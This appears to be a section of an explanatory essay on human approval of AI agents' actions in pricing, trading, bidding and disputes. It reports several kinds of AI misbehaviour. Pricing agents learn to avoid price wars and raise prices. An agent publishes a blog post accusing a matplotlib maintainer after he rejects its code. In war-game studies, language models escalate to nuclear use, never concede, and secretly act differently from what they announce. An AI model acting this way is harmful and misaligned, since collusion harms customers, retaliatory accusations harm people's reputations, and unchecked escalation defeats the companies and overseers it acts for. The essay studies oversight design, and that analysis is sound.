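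Many publications still quote older numbers. The 2020 working paper by Assad and co-authors estimated that margins rose 9% in markets with competition and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing algorithms. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses those figures and concludes that they "strongly suggest" the algorithms learned to collude.

That conclusion is plausible. If the software merely helped stations predict demand, a station with no competitors should have gained too. In markets where every station used the software, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise, as we would expect from the two-seller example.

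Still, nobody observed how the programs chose prices, or even which stations used them. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or petrol brands. If competing stations bought the same program, its supplier might have coordinated their prices, which is different from separate programs learning to avoid a price war.

Pricing programs can also produce high prices without colluding in any ordinary sense. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) describes a simple model in which two programs optimize only for immediate profit and never punish each other. Prices still repeatedly rise to collusive levels and then fall back. The German study is therefore good evidence that the software weakened competition, but weaker evidence of how it did so.

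### What would a person approve?

The strict rule would almost never apply to these prices. A seller can change a price a minute after posting it, so posting it is hardly irreversible, and selling a litre of petrol isn't high-stakes. The price is an offer to drivers, not a first approach to the competitor's software, even though that software reads it. A large quote to a company's purchasing agent might need approval, but the reviewer would still see only that one quote.

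The harm comes from the combined effect of thousands of small pricing decisions, especially how each seller responds to the others. A manager asked to approve a price increase from 1.78 to 1.79 can't tell whether the program is covering higher costs or avoiding competition.

The manager may also have no reason to object. In Fish and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.2, the agents followed their instructions and earned their firms more money. Sign-off works best when a bad decision hurts the company that reviews it, but here customers pay the higher prices and have no say in the sign-off.

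Human approval might still lower prices because it's slow. If a manager must approve every price change and does so once a day, a competitor that undercuts in the morning keeps its extra customers until the next day. In the two-seller example, that restores the $70 gain from undercutting. A mandatory delay without review would have the same effect. Either way, shops would also be slower to cut prices when their costs fell, which is a drawback for the customers the rule is meant to protect.

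### The landlords who could say no

The dispute over RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, is a rare chance to examine human approval of prices. The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six large landlords to the case. They alleged that the landlords shared confidential data through the software and used it to align their rents. If true, this would be a more familiar kind of collusion than two programs separately learning to collude, because the landlords had a common supplier.

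According to the amended complaint, printed in the Federal Register (2025), two of RealPage's products sent property managers a recommended rent for each type of apartment every morning. The manager could accept it, keep the previous day's rent or choose another. So by default a person approved the rents, although landlords could switch on a feature that accepted changes automatically within set limits.

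The complaint alleges that RealPage made it much easier to accept its recommendations than to reject them. A property manager could accept many at once, but had to give a specific business reason for each rejection. A RealPage adviser usually reviewed the rejections. If the adviser disagreed, the matter went to the regional manager, who was typically the property manager's boss.

RealPage also encouraged landlords to use automatic acceptance, according to the complaint. By default, the feature accepted rent changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. If a landlord was reluctant, advisers were supposed to suggest switching it on with limits of 0%, so that it accepted no changes. The advisers then only had to persuade the landlord to raise the limits.

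Between January 2017 and June 2023, landlords accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases, where accepting meant setting a rent within 1% of the recommended one. More than 85% of the final rents were within 5%:

| Distance from the recommended rent | Share of final rents |
|---|---|
| Within 1% | 40–50% |
| Within 2.5% | Nearly 60% |
| Within 5% | More than 85% |

The managers changed at least half of the recommendations by more than 1%, which suggests they weren't simply approving them. The government argues that the recommendations still influenced most rents. The acceptance rates don't measure that influence, because they don't show what the managers would have charged on their own. On a $2,000 apartment, for example, 5% is $100, and an experienced manager without the software might often have chosen a rent within $100 of the recommendation anyway.

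The complaint says the software used competitors' confidential data again when it turned the approved rent into prices for individual apartments and lease lengths, so even a landlord who rejected every recommendation would have set rents that partly reflected this data. For example, the software could set a higher price for a 12-month lease if many nearby leases were due to end at the same time.

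Human reviewers can also collude without the software. The complaint describes a property manager at the landlord Cortland who phoned two competitors in 2021 and learned their rents, to help decide how to handle the software's recommendations. It also alleges that executives at competing landlords compared their plans for raising rents. If these allegations are accurate, more human involvement might have weakened competition further.

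RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the settlement's terms. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may not use competing landlords' confidential data when it calculates a rent. It can train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases.

Other terms bar RealPage from obstructing landlords who want to reject a recommendation and from paying landlords to accept one. Each landlord must choose its own settings for automatic acceptance, and any limits must treat increases and decreases alike. None of these terms requires anyone to look at a rent before the software applies it.

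RealPage pays no financial penalty under its settlement with the Justice Department (Real Estate News, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*, 2025). A monitor will check its compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts for seven, though the government can end it after four. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The court also approved settlements with two of the landlords, Greystar and LivCor, that year.

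RealPage settled, so the government never had to prove its case at trial. No court decided whether the software raised rents, whether landlords had agreed to align them, or whether the approval process put unfair pressure on managers. Tenants who sue RealPage can't use the settlement as proof that the company broke the law. The case therefore doesn't prove that human approval failed, although the complaint shows how a company could design an approval process to discourage refusals.

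### What lawmakers chose instead

Lawmakers have mostly restricted shared software and data, and haven't required a person to approve each price. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing tools used by two or more companies that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits companies from using such a tool as part of an illegal agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing anyone to adopt the tool's recommended prices. The ban on coercion protects the freedom to refuse those prices, much as the RealPage settlement does.

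New York's law on rent-setting software took effect in December 2025, and RealPage sued to block it on free-speech grounds. The law targets software that collects data from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other lease terms. Because the law applies even if the software only recommends a rent, a landlord can't avoid it by having a manager approve every rent.

U.S. Senator Amy Klobuchar's Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, which she introduced in 2024 and again in January 2025, would go further but remains a proposal. It would ban companies from feeding competitors' confidential data into pricing algorithms, and courts would presume a price-fixing agreement when competitors share such data through an algorithm to raise prices. Companies would also have to disclose that they use algorithms to set prices, and competition authorities could audit those algorithms.

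These measures fit the allegations against RealPage better than they fit the simulations. Two petrol stations that buy different programs and use only public prices share neither software nor confidential data. Clark and Ershov note that competition law in most countries doesn't prohibit a company from adopting pricing software on its own, even if prices then rise. Outlawing high prices themselves would be hard, because a seller can have good reasons to charge more.

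Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them. A tester could cut a fake competitor's price and see whether the program responds in a way that discourages further cuts. The tester would have to use the same instructions and data as the company, since Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found that these choices can determine whether agents compete. The tester would also need to repeat the test when the company rewrites the instructions, because in Fish and colleagues' experiment a sentence or two in the instructions was enough to raise prices.

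## What do automated bidding wars and market crashes show?

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book on developmental biology. The price of one copy reached $23,698,655.93. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen explains how two pricing programs raised it that high.

Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, so that its copy was slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't have the book and would have to buy a copy if somebody ordered it, so it needed to charge a good deal more than profnath did.

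Either formula would have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price, but together they multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every round. At that rate, a $100 price reaches $23.7 million in ln(236,987) ÷ ln(1.268), or about 52 rounds, which is a little over seven weeks at one round a day. Eisen's figures fit this growth rate. On his second day of watching, bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds give almost exactly the peak. If bordeebook had charged 0.1% more than profnath instead of 27% more, both prices would have drifted slowly down.

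The day after the peak, somebody noticed, and profnath's price fell to $106.23. Eisen mentions no buyer, and used copies were on sale from $35.54, so nobody seems to have lost money. A listing is easy to change, so the strict rule would not have applied. A price cap of $500 would have stopped the climb after about seven rounds. Trading programs in financial markets can get into similar loops, but each of their trades commits money.

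### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

Worries about Greek debt had already pushed prices down that day. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

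High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. For example, if traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If these firms then trade the same contracts among themselves until volume doubles, it sells 1,800, even though no new buyer has appeared.

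| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
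| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their normal prices |

The pause lasted five seconds, and nobody had to approve it. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses in the stock market. It noted that the futures stopped falling at the pause, while share prices, without such a mechanism, kept falling steeply. CME Group was praising its own product, but the timing supports its argument.

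Pauses worked much less well in the stock market, where each firm had its own. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had software that stopped trading after a sharp price move so that people could check what was happening. Those people couldn't tell whether the prices were real or which trades the exchanges would later cancel. Many firms withdrew, and some traded by hand but couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume.

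With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a cent, the price of placeholder bids that nobody expected to use. Other trades went through at $100,000 a share. A rule that made every agent wait for human approval whenever conditions looked strange could have a similar effect, because most buyers might stop buying at once.

After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled every trade at a price at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who had sold one for $17 did not. Traders complained that the process was unclear. A firm that bought shares cheaply during the crash and resold them minutes later could end up owing shares it didn't have if the exchange cancelled only the purchase.

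People still disagree about how much the fund company's program mattered. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 afterwards, mostly while prices were rising, so the size of the sale can't explain the crash by itself. The market was also fragile, as the value of orders to buy E-minis had fallen 55% between early morning and 2:30. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, and alleged that these had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, but how much he contributed remains disputed.

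Requiring human approval would probably have changed little, because the company had already decided to sell $4.1 billion of futures and chosen how to do it. It had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. An approval request would have helped only if it had included a warning that the program had no minimum price.

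### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software malfunctioned for about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Many accounts give $440 million, which was Knight's first estimate.

Knight had stopped using a feature called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, so when customer orders using that switch reached the eighth server, they started the old feature. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was filled, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested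 the feature. The server kept sending trades for customer orders that it had already filled.

In this way, 212 small customer orders became more than 4 million trades. A person asked to approve the orders would have found nothing wrong with them. That person could not have kept up with the trades, which came at about 1,500 a second. Approving one trade per second would have taken 46 days without a break.

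Knight did have people watching. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made them malfunction too.

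The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30%, and let the others stand. By then the rules set that threshold for incidents affecting more than 20 stocks, and Knight Capital had traded 154. Most of its trades were at fairly ordinary prices, but it ended up with billions of dollars of shares it didn't want, and had sold billions more that it didn't own. The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

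### What regulators required instead of approval

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, so Knight was already subject to it. The rule requires brokers to block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an obviously wrong price or size, or look like duplicates. Knight had some of these controls, but none that could stop its router from sending the same order thousands of times. A $2 million limit that blocked further orders would have stopped the router long before it built up positions worth $6.65 billion.

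Regulators and exchanges added other protections over the next few years:

| Protection | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | Blocks orders that break the broker's limits | Set and review the limits; the chief executive certifies them every year |
| Price bands | Prevent trades too far from the recent average price, and pause a stock for five minutes if it stays at the edge of its band | Decide whether to trade when the pause ends |
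| Market-wide circuit breakers | Pause all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13%; at 20%, close the market for the day | Reassess their positions |
| Rules on clearly erroneous trades | Compare each trade with a reference price | Exchange officials decide which trades to cancel |

The price bands date from 2013. For most large companies' shares, they normally allow trades within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. They replaced a simpler trial, begun in June 2010, that paused a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% in five minutes.

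None of the market-wide circuit breakers triggered on 6 May 2010. The main indices were already down more than 4% when they dropped another 5% to 6%, so a 7% threshold would have stopped trading. The newer circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020.

Regulators did not require a person to approve each order. Such a rule would be ruinous for firms that constantly quote prices. Suppose a firm offers shares at $20.01 and news makes them worth $20.50. If the firm needs a minute to approve a new price, a faster trader can buy 10,000 shares at the old one, and the firm loses $4,900. To protect itself, the firm would have to charge everyone more or quote less often. A person approving each order would also have missed the problem at Knight, where the orders were dangerous only in total.

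People still decide how much risk to take, choose the trading program, and investigate after a pause. They also need to know when to disconnect a faulty system, and the SEC criticised Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on this.

Senior managers' signatures didn't help much. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certification, relying on a report that eight senior employees had signed. He didn't notice that the certification was worded incorrectly. It stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. All nine believed that Knight complied, but its reviews had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

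### How do language models bid?

An agent built on a language model can make mistakes that a simple trading program wouldn't. In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) had seven inexpensive models play a card game in which players auction animals and bargain over them. In one auction, DeepSeek v3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody bid against it.

This looks like the Amazon loop with only one seller, but it may not have been a mistake. The auction continued until every player passed in the same round, and each of the three rule-based programs in the study made more than half of its bids while already the highest bidder. The study doesn't rule out that the model placed a high value on the card.

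Bidding more money than the player had was a clearer mistake. The three rule-based programs never did it, and neither did the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, which outperformed all three. The worst model did it in 1.2% of auctions. A simple spending limit would catch this error. The models used little reasoning effort, so stronger ones at full effort may do better.

Auction design can also reduce errors. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four older models in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. For items worth up to $49, the models underbid by an average of $0.50 to $5.30, depending on the model. When the researchers instead showed them a rising price and asked at each step whether to stay in, the average error shrank to between $0.10 and $1.20, and most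 of the very large mistakes disappeared. More capable models were already bidding close to the right amount.

Other errors are harder to remove. Suppose five companies bid for a plot of land that is worth $100,000 to any of them, and their estimates range from $80,000 to $120,000. The company that guessed $120,000 is likely to win and overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found it in all five models tested, including a reasoning model that bid almost perfectly when it knew an item's value. A manager who sees only their own agent's estimate of $120,000 would have little reason to refuse a bid of $115,000, and people make the same mistake in experiments.

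Agents can also be slow to adapt. Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, had models sell products to 24 simulated customers over about 79 rounds, against three rule-based competitors. The most profitable model, Claude Opus 4.6, earned less than a third of what was possible with perfect hindsight. Partway through, half the customers changed what they wanted without warning. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved fastest before the change, but the share of sales they won then fell by an average of 19 percentage points and did not recover.

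A reviewer checking one of an agent's roughly 1,900 bids would see an ordinary product at an ordinary price. They would spot the problem much sooner on a chart of the agent's success rate.

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) simulated a market for locally produced electricity in which all the bidders were language models. Like the pricing agents that learned to avoid price wars, the sellers gradually pushed prices above the Nash equilibrium, where no trader can gain by changing only its own bids.

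### Markets that nobody can pause

The Flash Crash ended fairly well for many investors because exchanges could stop trading and cancel the worst trades. No one has that power over Ethereum, a public blockchain. Ethereum is a shared record of transactions kept by thousands of computers, and people can run programs on it that trade digital currencies.

In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) studied bots that competed to profit from other people's mistakes on the Ethereum blockchain. At the time, operators called miners added transactions to the blockchain in batches, about every 15 seconds, and usually put those that paid the highest fees first. If two bots spotted the same opportunity, the one that offered the higher fee usually got it.

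In November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure currency at ten times the market rate, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. A bot could make about $267 by buying the currency cheaply and selling it to them. Two bots competed for the trade by raising their fees. Within five seconds, one had raised its bid from about $1 to $5.13, which won. The other paid about $1.50 for its failed attempt.

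Both bots kept bidding for another eight seconds, presumably because they didn't yet know that the contest was over. In 13 seconds they made 85 bids between them. The winner's last bid would have brought the fees to nearly $300, more than the trade was worth. Most such trades went better for the bots, with the median winner keeping 65% of the money at stake. Daian and colleagues suspected that the bots had learned to hold back without any agreement.

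The people who made the mistakes did much worse. Several left public comments begging a bot's owner to return their money, and one called theirs "obviously a mistake transaction". The researchers couldn't verify these stories. But unlike someone who sold shares for a cent on 6 May 2010, these users had no exchange to ask for a cancellation. A warning before they sent an order at ten times the market rate would have helped them far more than an approval rule for the bots.

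A different auction has since replaced most of these public contests. As *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (2026) explains, specialist firms now assemble batches of transactions and bid to have theirs added to the record. Intermediaries called relays run the auction and hide each batch's contents until the operator choosing the winner has committed to that batch. Losing batches never enter the record. If the winning batch is invalid or doesn't pay what the firm promised, the firm's deposit covers the loss.

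About 90% of the operators who add batches were using this system in October 2025, according to *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025). *From PBS to ePBS* (2026) reports that a year later, the five largest relays handled about 90% of batches. So a market designed to have no centre now depends on a few intermediaries. They can make bidding more orderly, but they don't refund a trader who makes a mistake. A planned upgrade would build the auction into Ethereum and reduce the need for relays.

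Reid and colleagues distinguish shared environments, where the participating organisations accept common rules, from open ones, where nobody is in charge. Deals between companies' AI agents could happen in either. A marketplace for server hardware could adopt pauses and cancellation rules like a stock exchange's, but it would need to put them in its terms first. Quoine was found in breach of contract for reversing B2C2's trades when its terms did not allow it. Two agents that meet on the open internet have no such rules unless their companies agree on some.

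The market access rule is easier to copy, because its limits apply before an order leaves the broker. A company can put the same kind of limit on its own agent without anyone else's cooperation, and a bank or payment provider could refuse payments that exceed it. Such a limit would stop an agent from placing the same order a thousand times, whatever the counterparty did.

Price bands are harder to copy because they need a recent price. One cent is clearly the wrong price for a share that traded at $40 a minute ago, but a custom-built machine may have no recent price. The only available check on a $200,000 quote may be somebody who has bought similar machines.

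## Should an agent be able to open a dispute?

Unlike a contract, a complaint doesn't need the other side's agreement. If a buyer's agent files a $30,000 claim for late delivery, the supplier has to pay, defend itself or risk losing by default, even if the claim has no merit. Suppose the agent misread the delivery date and withdraws the claim a week later. By then the supplier has paid a lawyer and may have faced awkward questions from its bank.

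The strict rule's test of irreversibility misses this harm because it covers only the agent's own side. The buyer can often withdraw a claim and lose almost nothing, while the supplier still bears its losses. To cover disputes properly, a drafter would have to count harm to the other side too.

Disputes also provide the best practical justification for the condition about first moves. A supplier that misses the deadline for answering a claim may lose automatically, so making its agent wait for a manager who is on holiday could do real damage. The buyer who opens the dispute can usually wait for approval, although rights to claim expire and some contracts require prompt notice of a defect. A counterclaim, like any reply that goes further than the original message, should still count as a first move.

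### Copyright complaints by the million

Companies have used software to file complaints for well over a decade, mostly about copyright. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a film studio that finds a pirated copy online can send a notice to the website or search engine instead of suing. The provider must remove the material quickly to keep its protection from liability for what users post. The person who posted it can object with a counter-notice, but the provider must then wait at least 10 business days before restoring the material, and must restore it within 14 unless the studio goes to court.

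In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield studied more than 108 million removal requests from May to October 2013, nearly all sent to Google's web search. They and a team of law students checked a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand, all of which appeared to come from automated systems.

About 4.2% of the requests targeted material that clearly didn't match the work in the complaint. In one notice from the same period, a music trade association complained about a song by the singer Usher and targeted the film *House of Usher*. Altogether, 28.4% of the sample raised questions about validity, such as by failing to identify the work properly or targeting uses that copyright law might allow. Several senders also kept complaining about file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012. One enforcement firm, MarkMonitor, sent more than 57,000 such requests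 in six months.

A questionable request may still be valid. Over two-thirds of the requests targeted file-sharing or file-search sites, where many complaints were probably justified. Google reported removing 97.5% of the links it was asked to remove, which could mean that nearly all the requests were valid or that Google rarely looked closely. The data come almost entirely from one company in 2013. Google helped fund the research, though it didn't influence the methods or review the results before publication.

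People also sent many questionable requests. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, most senders were individuals and small businesses, and 70.2% of the requests were questionable. One person had sent more than half of the requests, but even without those, the questionable share was 36.8%. The two samples cover different kinds of material, so they don't prove that people make worse complaints than software. But they give little reason to think that a complaint is sound because a person sent it.

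Urban and colleagues found no counter-notices in either sample, and the providers they interviewed said people rarely used them. A system that relies on the accused to correct mistakes doesn't work well if they almost never respond.

Having people approve all 108 million requests, at 30 seconds each, would have kept about 900 people busy full time for the six months. At $25 an hour, this would have cost about 21 cents a request, or roughly $23 million, which the film and music industries could probably have afforded. A 30-second check would have caught *House of Usher*, but fewer of the cases that depend on who owns a work or how somebody has used it. The volume was also rising quickly. By August 2015, the public archive that supplied the data held complaints about more than 900 million web addresses.

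### What the reviewer has to ask

In February 2007, Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her young children dancing in the kitchen to a Prince song. An assistant in Universal Music's legal department, who searched YouTube for Prince's songs every day, watched the video and decided that the song was its focus. He added it to a takedown notice listing more than 200 videos. YouTube removed the video in early June and restored it in mid-July, after Lenz sent two counter-notices.

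So a person had reviewed this complaint before Universal sent it. His guidelines were to check whether the song was recognisable and prominent. They didn't mention fair use, the US rule that lets people use copyrighted work without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching and news reporting.

Lenz sued, and in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015) the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice, though this consideration "need not be searching or intensive". An owner who honestly believes that a video isn't fair use is safe, even if the belief is unreasonable, but one who never considers the question can be liable. The court also let Lenz seek nominal damages without proving that she had lost money. By then, eight years had passed without a jury hearing the case.

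The notice must include a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unlawful. If an agent sends it alone, it's unclear whose belief counts. The judges in *Quoine* faced a similar problem. Human sign-off would at least identify a person who held the belief.

But sign-off would have helped Lenz only if Universal had asked its reviewer whether the law might allow the video, not just whether the song was Universal's. The honest-belief standard also gives companies little reason to train reviewers well, since a reviewer who knows little about fair use can sincerely believe that a home video breaks the law.

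### An attack on a volunteer

An agent can accuse someone publicly without a formal procedure, as long as it has somewhere to publish. Scott Shambaugh describes such a case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In February 2026, he rejected code that an AI agent called MJ Rathbun had submitted to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts that he helps maintain. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside to help beginners learn. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

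About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally from people who had followed a link to its post instead of reading his account or the full discussion. The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the incident, but withdrew its article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations it attributed to him. The agent could have deleted its post at any time, but that wouldn't have changed the minds of people who had already read it.

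Shambaugh couldn't tell whether the agent had decided on its own to attack him. It ran on OpenClaw, software whose agents follow an editable file describing their personality. The default file includes instructions to have opinions and to "be resourceful before asking", which is close to the opposite of requiring human approval. Shambaugh thinks instructions like these could have led to the attack, but he also thinks it entirely possible that a person ordered it. The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. They had left it running for six days after the post appeared.

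If a person ordered the post, an approval rule would have changed nothing. If the agent acted alone, a checkpoint before publishing could have stopped it, but only if the operator had chosen to install one. Nobody could have enforced a legal duty against an operator they couldn't identify.

The strict rule wouldn't have applied in any case, because Shambaugh is human. That exemption is hard to defend, since a false accusation can hurt a person's reputation and career, and a company's purchasing software has neither. The rule would cover a copyright notice that Google's software processes, even though a mistake usually harms whoever made the web page. For disputes, it makes more sense to base the rule on who could be harmed than on whether software receives the complaint.

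### Do agents know when to back down?

An agent that opens disputes is less dangerous if it's also willing to settle them. The closest experimental evidence comes from simulated wars, which are very different from a dispute over late server deliveries.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. The countries could send messages and choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, for 150 simulations in total. They scored the actions by severity, from −2 for easing tensions to 60 for a nuclear attack.

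All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. GPT-3.5's average score in that scenario rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm used them in about 7% of its actions, and once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as part of its justification for a nuclear attack.

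Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have also escalated. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises, totalling 329 turns, between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, each side announced an intended action and then secretly chose its actual one, which could differ from the announcement.

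Tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for battlefield targets, were used in 95% of the games. The models' results depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline:

| Model | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

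GPT-5.2 was restrained when it had plenty of time, and its opponents took advantage. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive. Legal disputes involve many deadlines, so a company that tests its agent only on disputes with no time limit could underestimate how aggressive it would be in a real one.

The models never conceded in about 650 decisions, although their options included eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Two agents that behaved this way in a contract dispute would be in a slow commitment race, adding claims until their companies ran out of money or patience.

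The simulation also included accidents, which replaced a model's chosen action with a more severe one. The other side saw the action but didn't know it was a mistake. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and in two of those cases an accident had replaced a slightly less extreme action chosen by GPT-5.2. A claim that an agent files by mistake could cause similar trouble on a smaller scale. A manager who received the claim might phone to check whether it was intended, but an agent might file a counterclaim.

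We shouldn't read too much into these games. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, with fictional states and set conditions for victory. Some instructions encouraged aggression, for example by warning a country that its opportunity might not come again. A model told to win a war game may refuse to concede because conceding means losing. With 21 games spread over several scenarios, we can't estimate how often any of this would happen elsewhere. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

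Neither study had people play the same games, although Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious. They call their results a proof of concept and say different instructions could have made the agents more or less aggressive. Neither study tested whether a person asked to approve an attack would have refused.

A court also changes the incentives, because a judge can dismiss a bad claim or make the losing side pay, and a company doesn't win a lawsuit by making the biggest threat. The games therefore show that models can keep fighting when their instructions emphasise winning, but we can't infer from them how readily a purchasing agent would sue.

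Better tests would use ordinary commercial disputes and agents from different companies. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, AI developers had no framework for testing how their agents interact with one another's. Until such tests exist, a company that lets an agent open disputes should, as a precaution, also give it authority to settle them, with a stated minimum that it may accept.

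### Who gains from cheap complaints?

Many people with good claims never make them because complaining costs too much. If an airline owes a passenger $400 and a lawyer charges $500, suing loses money even if the passenger is certain to win. If an agent can prepare and file the claim for $2, pursuing it becomes worthwhile.

Unfortunately, it also makes weak claims worthwhile. A 1% chance of winning $400 is worth $4 on average, twice the cost of filing. Suppose that 1,000 passengers have a 60% chance of winning and another 10,000 have a 1% chance, and that the airline spends $60 answering each claim. If everyone files, the results are:

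| | Strong claims | Weak claims |
|---|---|---|
| Number filed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Average total paid to passengers | $240,000 | $40,000 |
| Airline's cost of answering | $60,000 | $600,000 |

The airline spends far more on answering weak claims than passengers gain from them, and it will probably raise fares to recover some of that cost. But without those claims, passengers would have lost the $240,000. A rule that stopped agents from filing would save the airline trouble, mostly at the expense of people it had treated badly.

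Asking passengers to approve each claim would barely reduce the number of weak claims. The minute it takes is worth about 40 cents at $25 an hour, so a weak claim would still make money on average. A $5 charge for losing would work better, because a weak claim would then lose the passenger about $3 on average, while a strong one would still gain about $236. But the charge has to stay small, or it will put off people with good claims and little money.

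Approval would do more to prevent mistakes like the duplicate snowboard. An agent that searches someone's email for delayed flights might claim compensation for a flight they never boarded, and they would spot the mistake immediately if asked to approve the claim.

Urban and colleagues think copyright law does too little to hold complainants responsible for their mistakes. They recommend requiring complainants to declare under penalty of perjury that their claims are accurate, and making it easier for victims of bogus notices to win damages. Both changes would give a company that files millions of notices a reason to test its software first, but they would do less to deter someone who can't be found or has no money.

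The airline could also use an agent to answer the claims. That would cut the $60, but then perhaps nobody would read either side's argument. Something similar happened with copyright notices. As the largest senders automated their notices, some of the providers receiving them automated their responses and stopped having people review most of them.

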